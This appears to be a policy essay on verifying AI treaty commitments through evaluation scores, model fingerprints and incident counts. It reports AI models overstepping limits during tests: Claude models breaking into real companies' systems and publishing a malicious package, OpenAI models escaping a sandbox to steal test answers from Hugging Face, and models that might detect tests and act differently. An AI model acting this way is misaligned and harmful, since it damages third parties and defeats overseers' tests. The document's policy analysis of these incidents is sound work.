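When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can say whether a company is above or below 2. The two sides of the nuclear test ban had the same difficulty with tests close to the 150-kiloton limit, and would have argued less if they had agreed in advance how to treat measurement error.

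Anthropic alone decided which non-public information to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A government can refuse to let IAEA inspectors in, but it has no comparable power to delete passages from their report to the agency's board. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing such details might cause the acceleration that the assessment was meant to warn about. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but outsiders still have to trust its judgment on the most important evidence.

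Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which is close to the figure that Dean and Larsen want auditors to verify. METR reached no conclusion on it. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

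A report on companies' internal models can be published without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The report covered the risk that AI agents might misbehave inside the companies, which is probably easier to discuss in public than the companies' methods for building better models.

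### Checking that the model tested is the model in use

An honestly obtained score is of little use if the developer later runs a different model. Inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles faced a physical version of this problem. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

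The nearest equivalent for a model is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all its parameters. Changing even one parameter produces a different fingerprint. An inspector could record the fingerprint during the test and compare it with that of the model in use. The owner would not have to hand over the parameters, but the inspector would need to know that the second fingerprint came from the model actually running.

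Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Writing in 2024, they expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined and well-funded government.

A matching fingerprint would also not guarantee that two systems behave the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Their parameters could therefore match while they answer a dangerous request differently. An inspector would also have to record the safeguards, instructions and tools, any of which a developer may change every week.

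A fingerprint can also change when the model's behaviour hardly does. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported observations it had made by 23 September on a version it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic announced the product on 9 November. If the parameters changed in between, the fingerprints would differ, and a treaty would need a rule for deciding whether the change was large enough to require a new test, perhaps a short repeat test on secret questions after every update.

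### Measurability, manipulability and consensus in evaluation scores

An outsider with access to a model can usually score it quickly. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, whereas the CFC-11 check took years. The score is most precise for models of middling ability on tasks that a computer can grade, and least precise for the most capable models, which a treaty would be about. Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

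Developers can change scores in many ways without making false statements, such as choosing among private versions of a model or deciding which tools it may use. Secret questions and outside testers make high scores hard to fake, so a high score could be convincing evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one, because the testers may not have got the best out of it. Tests of tendencies can likewise provide persuasive evidence of misbehaviour, but not of its absence. A treaty would often need evidence that a model is safe enough to use, which these tests are less able to provide. Inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear plants have a similar problem, but AI testers face the added difficulty that a model might detect the test and behave differently.

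Experts can agree on how to calculate a score and should get similar results if they use the same model, tasks and tools. They agree much less on what the score implies about how the model will behave outside the test. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Scher and Thiergart warn that secure chips and verified models would not make up for an immature science of testing.

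Rival governments could begin to find out how far their experts agree without revealing secrets. Each could test the same publicly available model with its own methods, predict how often the model will misbehave in a new setting, and compare its prediction with the other's and with what happens. The joint nuclear tests of 1988 served a similar purpose. However, a result about one AI model might not hold for its successor.

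## Counts of AI incidents

A count of AI incidents seems to measure harm more directly than an evaluation score, a stock of chips or a compute total, because it covers what has already gone wrong, while evaluations test for what might. But the count includes only incidents that someone has noticed, judged to qualify and reported.

### Three definitions and four intrusions

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that involved finding information hidden on a fictional company's machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

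Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying it as real. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the fourth incident in September. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

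Whether these events count depends on the definition:

| Definition | What it covers | Do the intrusions count? |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious incident" (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Arguably |
| "Critical safety incident" (California's SB 53) | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of its parameters, catastrophic harm, some cases of a model deceiving its developer outside a test | Almost certainly not |
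| "AI incident" (OECD) | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights | Yes |

Whether the intrusion counts as a serious incident under Article 3 of the EU AI Act may depend on whose data was in the database. If the data described people in the EU, the intrusion may have broken data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether stolen credentials and deleted records are "serious harm to property". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release, so the research model's intrusion might not count even if an identical one by a released model did.

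SB 53 sets a much higher bar. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's summary, and nobody died or was hurt. A state official applied the law to a more dramatic case in August. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, but the official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

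In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists almost the same harms as the EU but leaves out the word "serious". The intrusions clearly qualify under the OECD's wording.

The definitions also leave open how many incidents there were. Anthropic counts four, but they took place in seven separate runs, all in tests built by the same outside company. A regulator could reasonably record one, four or seven incidents.

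Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

### Why a rising count can be good news

A count of incidents combines three quantities:

*recorded incidents = events × share noticed × share reported*

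Anthropic's search shows how uncertain the share of incidents that get noticed can be. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it overlooked the transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The first two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so without that disclosure the recorded number might still be zero.

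Suppose that AI agents become safer, while developers get better at spotting intrusions and more willing to report them:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 1 million | 2 million |
| Intrusions | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those reported | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 150 |

Intrusions fall by 40 per cent, and intrusions per task fall by 70 per cent, but the recorded count triples.

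The first row is the denominator, and there is no agreement on what it should be for AI. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The one in 23,500 rate better indicates how often Claude breaks into real systems when it can, because Anthropic chose those runs because the model might have reached the internet in them. A company that wanted to look safe could publish the lower rate without stating anything false.

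### What the public databases collect

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, as Booth (2026) describes it in TIME. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute. These totals can change because editors keep adding older cases.

The database's count depends heavily on where its editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 109 new entries from February to April, after searches of Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. Another 148 followed from May to July. At least 15 of those concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

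The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the stories about AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The total rose from about 16,400 in the OECD's July figures to about 19,500 in December's. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

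Much of the difference comes from what the monitor includes. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed these among its entries for two days in November:

- A forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years
- Norway's restrictions on new data centres, because of worries about electricity
- A law professor's lecture notes, which Claude deleted and the professor later recovered
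- An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website

Each incident adds one to the total. The OECD also publishes incidents as a share of all AI news, and reports that this share has fallen. Using a share corrects for growing press interest in AI, but a month with many product launches would lower it without making anyone safer.

Both collections also miss whatever journalists don't hear about, as the OECD acknowledges. Anthropic's January intrusion could not have appeared in either before September.

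### What mandatory reporting has produced

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office. Each report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. California exempted these reports from its public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Illinois and New York have also passed incident reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

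For models with systemic risk, the EU requires serious incident reports "without undue delay". Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. For high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives deadlines of 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

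These laws have so far produced very little that the public can count. The most informative reports of 2026 were voluntary. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean their models had caused no such incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

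OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A lower reporting threshold would help more with incidents that a company knows about but would rather not mention than with incidents nobody has looked for. Employees could reveal some of the remaining incidents, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to the law had narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection.

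### Software flaws recorded in 2026

Better detection can sharply raise a count, as it did for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that hackers exploit. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has become very good at finding flaws. Many of them had probably been in the software for years, so the doubled count does not mean that software became twice as dangerous.

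The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which is 1,400 of 100,000 flaws but fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. If the extra flaws had been harmless, the share should have fallen by about half. The number of exploited flaws therefore seems to have doubled as well, although investigators may also have become better at noticing attacks.

The second figure is useful because it separates flaws that someone has exploited to do damage from those that have only been found. AI incidents have no equivalent figure yet. They are also harder to count than software flaws, because researchers give each software flaw a standard identifier and other experts can usually reproduce it.

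### Rewards for silence and the reply from aviation

Suppose a treaty allowed each country 100 AI incidents a year. The country in the example above would comply in the first year, when it had 1,000 intrusions, and break the treaty in the second, when it had 600. The easiest way back under the limit would be to search fewer transcripts. This is an especially harmful case of Goodhart's law, because searching less also deprives developers of the information they need to prevent the next incident.

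A company could also technically comply with the rule by counting several intrusions with the same cause as one, or by describing a model's misbehaviour as a fault in the test equipment. Anthropic's July explanation was probably sincere, but a company with a quota to meet would have had a reason to keep that explanation.

Aviation deals with this problem by separating reports from accidents. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

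Aviation accidents are counted separately. A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them, and an event counts as an accident only if it involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Statisticians can divide the total by flights or hours flown to get a rate. An airline would struggle to hide a crash, so it gains little by not reporting one.

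AI developers could use the same division and report near misses to a body that has no power to fine them. It is harder to find AI events that resemble crashes. A robotaxi collision does, because it happens on a public street, the car has a known operator, and the operator knows how many miles its cars drove. With most other events, outsiders may see the harm without seeing that AI caused it. A family knows that someone has died, but the conversations that might show a chatbot's part in the death may be on a company's servers. The registry's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package without revealing that an AI model had uploaded it. Hugging Face detected and shut out its intruders days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

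An AI agent that copies files or disables a safeguard inside its developer's network may leave no trace visible to outsiders. These events may be the best early warning of a loss of control, but they are also the easiest to hide.

### Incident alerts between governments

Governments have begun to agree to share alerts about AI incidents, which is less ambitious than counting them. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Separately, after a summit in September, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence'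 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Alerts can be useful even if nobody knows what share of incidents they cover. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told KQED that if a foreign state had attacked Hugging Face in the same way, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". If a company's AI agents accidentally break into a rival country's systems, the company's government has a strong reason to say so quickly. It has much less reason to admit an incident the rival has not noticed, so the alerts would be a poor guide to the total number of incidents.

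### Measurability, manipulability and consensus in incident counts

Outsiders can count deaths, crashes and some intrusions, but they often can't tell whether AI was responsible. To learn about anything that happens inside a company, they depend on the developer to search its own records. Even a willing developer may need months to do this, as Anthropic did for the January intrusion.

A developer can lower its incident count more easily than any other number in this comparison, because it only has to stop looking for incidents. A disclosed incident is good evidence that something went wrong, since a developer would find it hard to exaggerate the seriousness of a real intrusion and has little reason to try. But a low count is almost no evidence of safety unless the developer also shows how hard it searched.

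The EU and OECD definitions cover closely similar kinds of harm but differ on how severe the harm must be. Neither specifies how many incidents a chain of events counts as, or what denominator to use for the total. Rival experts would probably agree more easily on a short list of events, such as deaths and break-ins to another country's systems, each with its own denominator, than on a single total that counts a stolen database and a jobs forecast equally.
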